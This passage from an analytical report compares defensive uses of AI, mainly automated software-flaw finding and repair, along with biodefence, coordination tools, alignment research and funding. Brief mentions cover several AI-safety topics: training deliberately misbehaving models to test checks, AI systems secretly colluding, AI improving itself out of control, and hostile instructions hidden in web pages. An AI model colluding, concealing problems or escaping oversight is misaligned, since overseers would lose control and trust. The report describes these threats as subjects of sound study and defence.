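Persuasion is a harder case for the foundation's approach. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did. Buterin lists manipulation among his three routes to an AI takeover. The danger may be as near as a biological attack and could be large, yet none of the foundation's four areas is devoted to it. A defence would also be much harder to test than a pathogen monitor, because people can change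 their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones.

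## What AI developers said they would build for defence, and what they released

AI developers have built most of their defensive tools for cybersecurity. Since late 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all produced software that finds flaws in code and helps to repair them, and they give vetted defenders access to their strongest hacking models. They have released much less for biological defence and very little designed specifically for judgement or coordination. In their early statements, developers emphasised other kinds of defence. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's most prominent defensive plan was to automate research on keeping AI systems under control.

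Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make much the same argument about cybersecurity: AI makes flaws easier to find, so defenders need to find them first. Google's *A summer of security* says AI agents can give defenders an edge that no earlier tool could. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) warn that people alone will struggle to keep up with the flaws AI is finding. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an effort to secure critical software before attackers can use similar models against it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) puts more weight on repair, because reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw. None of these statements ranks cybersecurity against other defences.

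| Statement | Tool | Date | Who may use it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: automate alignment research within four years | None for outsiders | – | – | Funded; OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 |
| Google, 2025: AI agents can give defenders a new edge | Big Sleep, which finds flaws | Late 2024 | Google; outsiders see its published findings | In use |
| Popa and Flynn, Google DeepMind, 2025: offer automatic repair to all software developers | CodeMender | Research, October 2025; wider previews, July 2026 | Google Cloud customers and some open-source projects | In use, as a preview |
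| OpenAI, 2026: put the equivalent of a security engineer beside every developer | Codex Security, formerly Aardvark | Private test, October 2025; preview, March 2026 | Developers, on code they own | In use |
| OpenAI, 2026: keep advanced defence from being concentrated in a few hands | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Full version, June 2026 | Defenders whom OpenAI has verified | In use |
| OpenAI, 2026: bring maintainers repairs, not just more reports | Patch the Planet | June 2026 | Participating open-source projects | In use |
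| Anthropic, 2026: secure critical software before attackers have similar models | Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | April 2026 | About 50 partners at first | In use |
| Anthropic, 2026: help more organisations defend themselves with public models | Claude Security | Public beta by May 2026 | Enterprise customers | In use |
| Microsoft, 2023: let defenders work at the speed of AI | Security Copilot | Preview, 2023; general sale, 2024 | Paying customers | In use |
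| Meta, 2023: help developers build safely with open models | Purple Llama, later LlamaFirewall | December 2023; April 2025 | Anyone | In use |

Microsoft's Security Copilot helps analysts investigate attacks. Meta's tools mostly protect applications that contain AI from threats such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page. They do little for the older software that IFP wants to rewrite.

Nine months after Popa and Flynn said they hoped to release CodeMender publicly, Google opened it to cloud customers, but kept the version with its specialised cyber model for a few governments and trusted partners (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Anthropic's access rules also depend on the user. In June 2026 it invited about 150 more organisations into Glasswing, and in October it merged the partnership into a programme with three levels (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful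 AI models to more security teams*). The first level covers work such as investigating an intrusion, and individual researchers can apply. The second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The third is for testing power grids, flight systems and similar systems, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

### From a crash to an accepted repair

Google's service for open-source projects is a good example of how a repair tool works. It builds on OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016 and which tests programs by "fuzzing", or running them again and again on odd or broken inputs until something crashes. A crash is good evidence of a real fault, so OSS-Fuzz raises few false alarms, but it used to leave maintainers to write the repairs. In July 2026 Google connected it to CodeMender. Between them, Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, and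 Popa and Flynn describe these steps:

1. OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of the crash and the surrounding code.
2. CodeMender investigates several possible causes at once, with a debugger and other tools. The mistake may be far from the crash. In one case the crash report showed a program overrunning a block of memory, but the real error lay in how it kept track of elements in an XML file.
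3. CodeMender writes a patch, and a second AI component compares the old and new code for unwanted changes.
4. The system builds the patched program in isolation, checks that the crash has gone and runs the project's tests.
5. A Google engineer reviews the patch, at least while the service is in beta.
6. The maintainers receive the patch with the report and decide whether to accept it.

The service covers only memory errors in C and C++, the kind that The Great Refactor targets. It sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code. Its code, like The Great Refactor's translations, may change a program's behaviour in ways that the project's tests miss.

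CodeMender can also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Google used it on libwebp, a widely used image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert checks that memory accesses stay within bounds. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without their owners clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most similar flaws in the parts of the library where Google added the annotations.

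In CodeMender's first six months, open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes. Kilian and Ingram don't give a figure for the newer service.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629.

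Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That is double the share in May, when they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to dashboard text posted to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The share is still low, mainly because of a shortage of people. Anthropic found in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

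In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck attributes 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited only two of the flaws. He also counted just 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. Garrity divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings. The resulting rate, below 0.6%, makes the programme look like a "staggering failure". But nobody had yet told maintainers about most of those findings, so the 5,087 reported flaws are a fairer basis. Even so, 217 and 629 are far apart for figures from the same update of Anthropic's site.

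Garrity's comparison over time is more damaging. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) promised to steadily shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings, while the ledger gained 15 repairs. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same two months. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* gives another reason for at least part of the rise, which is that many of Anthropic's reports duplicated its other findings.

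Anthropic agrees that other people increasingly find the same flaws it does. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Secrecy protects users less if an attacker's model can find the same flaw. But some maintainers have missed the 90-day deadline, and publishing sooner could expose their users before a patch exists. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

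In October Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that repeatedly checks critical open-source projects and sends the results directly to maintainers who have applied for it, leaving them to sort through the findings. Garrity reports that the curl project, whose software many other programs use to transfer data, had published 34 of the scanner's reports. Its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94% is much higher, but it applies to findings that outside firms had reviewed and includes real bugs that a maintainer may never consider worth fixing. Curl is only one program, and a heavily examined one, but its results show how a scanner can add to maintainers' work.

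Companies that can repair their own code fix many more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed to businesses working on their own software. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). Its tools Big Sleep and CodeMender also check new Chrome code every day, and in May they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users.

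Finding flaws and writing patches used to be the slow steps at Chrome, but now users are often the source of the delay. Google can triage and fix a flaw, then test and release the patch, within a day or two, but people may put off restarting the browser. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch in Chrome's public code and work out what the flaw was. Google is therefore trying two security releases a week and developing a way to update most of the browser while it runs.

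The largest totals are the hardest to check. CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from only 33 organisations, which together with Anthropic had released a little over 9,300 patches. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the US national vulnerability database recorded 45,207 flaws from all sources worldwide between January and late July. Most of the partners' findings therefore can't have separate entries there, and outsiders can't count them.

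OpenAI reported far larger figures for its customers' code than for open-source software. In Patch the Planet, its open-source programme, security researchers check each finding and test a patch before contacting the maintainers. By early October 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* listed 858 issues in 41 projects and 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. Some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision. For customers using Codex Security, OpenAI claimed in June that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and that software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The human figure is the better one to use, since a finding can also disappear from a scan because someone deleted the code or because it was never a real flaw. No outside body appears to have checked either programme as Garrity has checked Anthropic's.

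Big Sleep has a shorter public record. It grew out of work by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team that searches for security flaws, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that its first published batch contained twenty flaws in widely used open-source programs. The discovery of the SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use is more impressive than the size of the batch, because it is a rare case where the defender demonstrably acted first.

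### Biology: safeguards and tools

In biology, developers have put most of their visible effort into restricting their own models. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using it to make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent two months later. These safeguards may prevent an attack, but a health agency can't use them to detect an outbreak.

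Defenders outside the AI companies have fewer tools. Some groups screen DNA with OpenAI's biology model, but OpenAI made it for general life-science research. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to offer outsiders a dedicated biodefence product.

Microsoft has come closest to a biological version of finding and patching flaws. In *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise the new versions. They then worked with the software's makers on an update that suppliers could install. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The project could move quickly because nearly all of it was done on computers, whereas collecting and transporting samples slows outbreak detection.

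Most of the developers' other biological work is grants to others. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up a joint AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven projects that share more than $5 million. One, at the California Institute of Technology, would use AI to detect protein-based threats. The other biological projects seem mostly to test what AI models can do. The OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity programme, which Taylor announced, also funds other people's work.

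### Few products for judgement and coordination

In 2023 OpenAI funded experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave, and in January 2024 it announced a team to build such a process into its models. This would help people govern OpenAI's systems, but not make other collective decisions, such as how a city council should settle a planning dispute.

Google DeepMind built something closer to Forethought's coordination tools. The "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, uses participants' opinions on a political question to draft a statement the whole group might support, then revises it after they criticise it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and discussion left the groups less divided. Google doesn't appear to have turned it into a public product.

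Google has an epistemic product, SynthID, which places a hidden mark in AI-generated images, text and other media, and lets people check for it. The checker can detect only content that carries the mark, so finding no mark doesn't show that a photograph is genuine. None of the three companies appears to have released a dedicated tool for tracking the reliability of public figures, negotiating between rivals or verifying a treaty.

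More recent promises are for research. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects, with results due in 2027. One will test whether AI can help assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. Another, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will examine whether countries can legally share information about AI's biological risks and will design a basic system for doing so. The promised results are mainly reports, datasets and prototypes, though the projects could eventually lead to useful tools.

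### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is the defensive use of AI that developers have named most often. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a four-year plan to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then run it with large amounts of computing power on the problem of controlling systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would use AI to help people judge work too hard for them to assess alone, search models for hidden problems, and deliberately train badly behaved models to test whether its checks caught them. In May 2024 the project's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

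Leike moved to Anthropic to continue this line of work, and by August 2026 Anthropic had automated researchers of its own. A bank or a ministry can't adopt these the way it might adopt a code scanner, because any protection comes indirectly through safer models. It's also hard to tell whether they give safety an advantage, since, as Forethought worries, automation may spread from one field of research to another. To judge the net effect, an outsider would need to know how much computing power and staff time each kind of research received. OpenAI evidently sees some danger here too, since one of its 2026 grants pays the Institute for Security and Technology to define warning signs of AI improving itself out of control.

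### Why cybersecurity came first

Counting products exaggerates small differences, because one company may sell as three tools what another sells as one. But funding shows the same pattern. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months, whereas its 14 policy grants share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, and only five of them are about making society more resilient. The gap in real cost is smaller, because OpenAI sets the price of the access it subsidises. A general product such as ChatGPT may also affect public judgement more than any tool on the roadmaps. OpenAI says that a billion people use it, and many of them presumably do so to find out what is true.

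Urgency explains the timing of many releases in 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, which gave it good reason to hurry. But Google had Big Sleep in 2024 and OpenAI was testing Aardvark in 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Developers also describe biological misuse as urgent, but they have not released a comparable set of tools to defend against it.

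Ease of checking explains the details better. Google began its open-source repair service with memory errors that cause a crash, because a computer can confirm both the fault and much of the repair. Microsoft's protein project had a similar advantage. Nobody can test an AI treaty negotiator that way. Ease of checking explains what developers can build, but not why they give some of it away.

Companies also earn money from security. Anthropic offered the first preview of Claude Code Security to its business customers, with free access for open-source maintainers who applied, and Google sells CodeMender through its cloud business. Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* that Daybreak put OpenAI into more direct competition with Anthropic. But a company interested only in immediate sales would have had little reason to keep Mythos Preview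 from most of its customers.

Reputation may also matter, since companies whose models make hacking easier have an interest in being seen to help the victims. Garrity wondered at the launch whether Glasswing was largely marketing. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's ledger partly addresses his objection by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding before the details. People can later use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding, but not that the flaw is real. The dashboard also includes the poor repair figures that critics use, which suggests that it isn't purely publicity.

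Biology is the most useful comparison because work there would be urgent and good for a company's reputation, but much of it is slow to test and has few paying customers. The shortage of biological tools suggests that urgency and reputation aren't enough to get tools built. It can't show whether ease of checking matters more than sales, because cybersecurity offers both. Free repairs for volunteers are weak evidence against the sales explanation, since the companies' paying customers depend on the same open-source code. OpenAI's subsidised access and the free Claude subscription that Anthropic gives eligible maintainers both last six months. What happens after that may be better evidence, because either company could keep paying for people who will never become customers.

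## What funders and governments paid for

Foundations and governments don't have to sell what they pay for, so their budgets may show their priorities more directly than a company's products do. But budgets also depend on prices, on politicians' preference for projects they can open publicly, and on what work people offer to do. A field with twenty capable teams can absorb much less money than cybersecurity, where thousands of firms can take it. Calls for proposals avoid part of this problem because the funder chooses the topics before it knows who will apply.

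It also matters whether a funder publishes commitments, awards or payments. A commitment is a promise to spend, often over many years. An award goes to a named recipient, and a payment is money that has left the funder's account. The OpenAI Foundation's figures differ greatly across the three.

### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for life sciences and AI resilience, but it has not published how the money will be split between them. In March 2026 Taylor said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year in those two programmes, as well as in jobs and community work. Part of that $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion, so the two figures can't be added.

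The OpenAI Foundation spent far less in earlier years. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts the 2024 total at about $7.6 million. About a quarter of that went to AI safety: $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling superhuman AI. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Community nonprofits received $40.5 million that year through the foundation's People-First AI Fund. That seems to leave about half a million dollars for everything else, so the foundation spent very little on defence in the year it made the pledge.

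Its larger announcements in 2026 were these:

- $100 million in April for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease.
- $250 million in May to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, as reported in La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).
- More than $130 million for AI resilience, which Zaremba said the foundation was still finalising in the middle of the year.
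- More than $125 million in September for open scientific datasets, announced by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.
- $50 million in October for 163 community nonprofits, listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

These come to at least $655 million, of which resilience accounts for about a fifth. Life sciences and jobs each received considerably more, but it is too early to conclude that the foundation puts resilience third, because Zaremba said more resilience grants were coming and the announced total may be incomplete. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. If so, the announcements above leave out roughly $300 million, some of which may have gone to resilience.

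Zaremba also promised to share the resilience grants publicly soon. In early November, the OpenAI Foundation's news page listed ten posts, but none had a title announcing the grants. SecureBio has disclosed its own grant for outbreak detection. Without details of the other grants, outsiders can't tell whether biology received most of the $130 million or a small part.

The foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so $1 billion is about 0.6% of its wealth. It would have to sell shares or borrow against them to spend much of the rest, but it could evidently afford to give far more than it has so far. The amounts it has given probably depend at least as much on how quickly a new organisation can hire staff and find projects as on its priorities.

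Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have even larger sums for philanthropy, but La Nación notes that neither had published detailed plans for them. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would give 5% of the company to a fund for the public good. La Nación calculates that this would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion.

### OpenAI's own grants and credits

OpenAI the company also gives money and access to its models. In August 2026 it awarded 14 policy grants from a call that drew more than 400 responses. The grants include $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project. Five projects are on resilience and nine are on the economy, covering subjects such as taxes and job benefits. One of the resilience projects, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, will use AI agents to simulate how households would respond to a government policy, then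 check the simulations against responses to past policies, which is an unusually good test. The project is close to the kind of epistemic tool Forethought wants.

The split between nine and five is weak evidence of how OpenAI ranks jobs against pandemics. The company had asked applicants to develop ideas from its April paper on industrial policy, so proposals on the economy were bound to do well.

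OpenAI started a $1 million cybersecurity grant programme in 2023 and added $10 million in credits for its models in February 2026, according to the programme text copied in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. In September 2026 it made a $1 billion offer, which includes training and technical help and starts with essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

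The $1 billion is a thousand times the size of the original programme, but it comes as credits rather than cash. Recipients can use credits only to run OpenAI's models, not to hire an engineer, and a small water company may have nobody to act on what the models find. Unused credits also cost OpenAI nothing. The $1 billion is good evidence that OpenAI gives cyber defence high priority, but adding it to cash grants would make funding for every other kind of work look negligible.

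### Smaller private funders

The other private funders mostly support research on AI safety. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. At about the same time, Schmidt Sciences, the science charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Coefficient Giving also supports epistemic work separately through forecasting, which it made its own programme in 2024.

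The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, mainly from Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. It asks several advisers to judge applicants separately, then uses software to combine their judgements into a list of grants, so its total reflects the priorities of several people who may have disagreed sharply. Buterin's grants and the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship are also smaller private efforts.

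Much of the money pays for measuring dangers. The developers' joint AI Safety Fund, to which Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also contributed, had more than $10 million. Of the eleven projects the Frontier Model Forum announced, three are on cybersecurity. Judging by their titles, all three test what AI can do or how much it helps people, and none would build a defence. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to study whether AI models' scores on biology tests reflect what the models can achieve in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

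The Hewlett project could be more valuable than many tools. The case for starting with biology depends partly on whether high test scores translate into laboratory skill, and $3.4 million is a modest price for better evidence on that question. The evidence will protect people only once a government or company acts on it.

Two funders support work closer to Forethought's first two groups. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, makes small grants, typically between $10,000 and $100,000, for work that includes AI for security, cooperation and better reasoning. The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million. Much of its research concerns how AI systems behave towards each other, including whether they might secretly collude, rather than tools that help people cooperate.

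The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants. On a generous count, five of them describe research on helping people deliberate, agree or cooperate. Some fellows receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Even if all 14 received the full amount, these payments would total less than $1.7 million. A shortage of applicants can't be the whole reason for the small sum, though not all 240 would have been worth funding.

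### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence agency DARPA ran the largest public contest for a defensive AI tool, the AI Cyber Challenge. It announced the contest in August 2023, months before Buterin's essay and two years before *The Launch Sequence*. The US health research agency ARPA-H joined DARPA because hospitals are frequent targets of cyberattacks.

Teams had to build a system that found and repaired software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. A system scored by producing an input that triggered a flaw, and scored more by submitting a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Speed and accuracy also counted, so a team couldn't win by submitting thousands of guesses. The rules gave more weight to repair from the start, whereas Anthropic and others have found that their own programmes fall behind on repair.

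Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025:

- Between them, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43.
- They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for these.
- An average task cost about $152 and took about 45 minutes.

The share of planted flaws that the teams found had more than doubled since the semifinal a year earlier. Better models, another year of engineering and a different set of programs all help explain the improvement, so it isn't a clean measure of progress in AI.

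The cost figure covers running a system on a task, whether or not the attempt led to a repair, and leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system. Prizes over the whole contest came to $29.5 million, or nearly $700,000 for each planted flaw repaired. DARPA was buying systems that other people could reuse, which is why it paid far more than the patches alone would justify. It required the finalists to release their software as open source, and offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated it into programs used in critical infrastructure.

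Much work remains after a contest, as one finalist's later project shows. The security company Trail of Bits came second and later joined OpenAI in running Patch the Planet. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), by 25 October 2026 the programme had recorded 1,995 findings in 68 projects and written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466. That was up from 143 accepted in early October, but 1,316 findings still had no patch.

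Trail of Bits also checked more than 130 changes that maintainers had accepted and found that they introduced 21 new problems. Sixteen affected what the software did, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. None broke a security protection. The company was reviewing patches that its own engineers had helped prepare, so a less careful process might do worse. The contest's automated tests could easily have missed some of these problems.

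DARPA's contest is one of the clearest cases of a government paying to take a tool on the roadmaps from proposal to working software. A similar contest for treaty negotiation would need human judges, and teams might learn to please the judges instead of settling disputes.

### The United Kingdom

Most of Britain's programmes support AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who coauthored IFP's proposal on AI hardware, designed the programme.

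It applies formal verification to what an AI system does. Suppose a powerful AI proposes a schedule for balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and specify precisely what must not happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI then has to supply a proof that its schedule keeps the chance of this below an agreed limit. A much simpler program, which people can understand and trust, checks the proof and blocks the schedule if the proof fails, so operators could use the AI without having to trust it.

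The proof is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If the engineers left out the effect of a heatwave on the lines, a schedule could pass the check and still cause a blackout. People have a good chance of writing an adequate model for a grid, but it's much harder to see how anyone would write one for an AI that advises a government.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds a wider range of research, including economics, game theory and cryptography. It had more than £27 million after OpenAI contributed $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence which projects the institute selects. It says it supports outside researchers partly because they can pursue ideas that don't fit any company's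 roadmap.

The institute also announced £8.5 million in 2024 for "systemic" safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects. The first funding round offered up to £200,000 per project, enough for a study or a prototype. The OpenAI Foundation now uses the term "resilience" for something close to systemic safety.

Biology then received more than any of these. The government is putting £100 million into the AI biosecurity laboratory it announced in October 2026, and Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits and access to models. The companies' share is nominally up to twice as large as the government's, but it can't pay for staff, equipment or a building. The cost of laboratories probably explains much of why biology received more.

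### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its more than 90 recommended actions were meant to speed up American AI, but several were defensive:

- In cybersecurity, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for sharing information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.
- In biology, institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would also help suppliers share information about suspicious customers.
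- In AI safety, DARPA would lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and a federal centre would test advanced models for national-security risks.

The plan offers little for judgement or coordination. The nearest item would help courts detect fake evidence made with AI.

The plan was a statement of policy with no budget of its own, so it can't be compared with the grant programmes by size. Screening DNA orders, for example, might prevent more harm than an expensive laboratory, but a government could make it the top priority and spend almost nothing on it, because under the DNA rule the suppliers and their customers would bear most of the cost.

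Publishing the plan did not turn its recommendations into law either. In December 2025, Congress enacted a defence authorisation act that required the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys. This requirement overlaps with the plan's aim of making AI systems secure, and with Sella Nevo's proposal for protecting models from foreign states. But an authorisation act mainly sets duties and spending limits, and Congress provides the money separately.

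### What can be added up

| Kind of work | Programme | Period | Purpose | Committed or planned | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Future of Life Foundation fellowship, partly coordination | 2025 | Prototypes and roadmaps | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | No total published | No total published |
| Coordination | Cooperative AI Foundation | From 2021 | Research on cooperation involving AI | $15m | 14 fellowships in 2026; no total | No total published |
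| Cyber | AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–25 | Automatic repair of software | $1.4m more for integration | $29.5m in prizes | Not listed separately |
| Cyber | OpenAI cybersecurity grants | From 2023 | Tools for defenders | $1m, plus $10m in credits | No total published | No total published |
| Cyber | OpenAI's Daybreak offer | Six months from 2026 | Access for essential services and poorer organisations | $1bn in subsidised access | No total published | Not a cash programme |
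| Biological | UK AI biosecurity laboratory | Announced 2026 | Research on AI and biosecurity | £100m, plus up to £200m in credits and access | – | – |
| Biological | Hewlett Foundation grant | 2026 | Check biology tests against laboratory ability | – | $3.4m | No figure published |
| AI safety | ARIA, Safeguarded AI | From 2024 | Proofs that an AI's actions are safe | £59m | No total published | No total published |
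| AI safety | UK Alignment Project | From 2025 | Independent alignment research | Over £27m | No total published | No total published |
| AI safety | UK systemic safety grants | From 2024 | Protect institutions and infrastructure | £8.5m | No total published | No total published |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving call | 2025 | Technical safety research | About $40m | No total published | No total published |
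| AI safety | Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | Science of AI safety | – | $10m | No figure published |
| Mixed | AI Safety Fund | From 2023 | Mostly evaluation of AI models | Over $10m | Over $5m to 11 projects | Over $5m |
| Mixed | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | Mostly AI risk | – | About $34m | No figure published |
| Mixed | OpenAI policy grants | 2026–27 | Economic policy and resilience | – | $1m, plus up to $1m in credits | No figure published |
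| Mixed | OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | 2026 | Biology, cyber, model safety, young people | Over $130m | Few recipients named | No breakdown published |

Few funders publish payments by programme, so there is no useful total for money spent. Commitments and awards allow a rough comparison. AI safety has about £95 million from the three British programmes and $50 million from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. Biology has £100 million plus a further $3.4 million. Cybersecurity has a little over $30 million in cash and about $1 billion in credits and subsidised access. Coordination has $15 million, much of it for research on AI systems. No epistemic programme has a published total.

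These sums cover different periods, and some of the money appears under both the funder that gave it and the programme that received it, so adding them all up would count it twice. For example, the Alignment Project's £27 million includes OpenAI's $7.5 million, and OpenAI's nonprofit, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn all helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. Governments also pay for disease monitoring, secure software and forecasting within ordinary health and defence budgets, so the true totals are higher.

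The published funding totals for AI safety and biology are too close to show reliably which received more. Whichever received most of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million would be clearly ahead. Published funding for judgement and coordination tools is much lower, and funders would have to be spending several times that amount to close the gap.

But the tools may simply be cheap to start. Twenty fellows on the Future of Life Foundation's highest stipend would cost $1 million, a small fraction of the price of a laboratory. A funder could make judgement its top priority, support every good team it found, and still spend most of its money on biology.

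## Why the roadmaps order the same tools differently

The roadmaps differ more on where to start than on which tools are worth having. The March 2025 memo from Forethought and the January 2026 call for proposals from IFP both cover all ten applications in the table below, if a few loose matches count. Neither ranks the ten, so they differ in what they emphasise and in the criteria behind that emphasis.

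In the table, "first" means the author starts with a tool or gives it more weight than the others. An (s) marks what the author states and an (i) marks an inference. Every absence is an inference, since none of these documents lists rejected tools.

| Application | Buterin, 2023 and 2025 | Forethought, memo, Mar 2025 | IFP, collection, Aug 2025 | IFP, call, Jan 2026 | Forethought, sketches, Feb 2026 | Zaremba, 2026 |
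|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | Included (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) |
| Fact-checking | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) |
| Negotiation | Included (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) |
| Treaty verification | Included (i) | Included (s) | Included (i) | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) |
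| Software repair, including formal verification | Included (s) | Included (i) | First (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | First (s) |
| Protection of model weights | Absent (i) | Included (s) | Included (s) | Included (i) | Absent (i) | Absent (i) |
| Screening of DNA orders | Absent (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | Included (i) | Absent (i) | First (i) |
| Pathogen detection | First (i) | Included (s) | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | First (s) |
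| Automated alignment research | Absent (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | First (i) |
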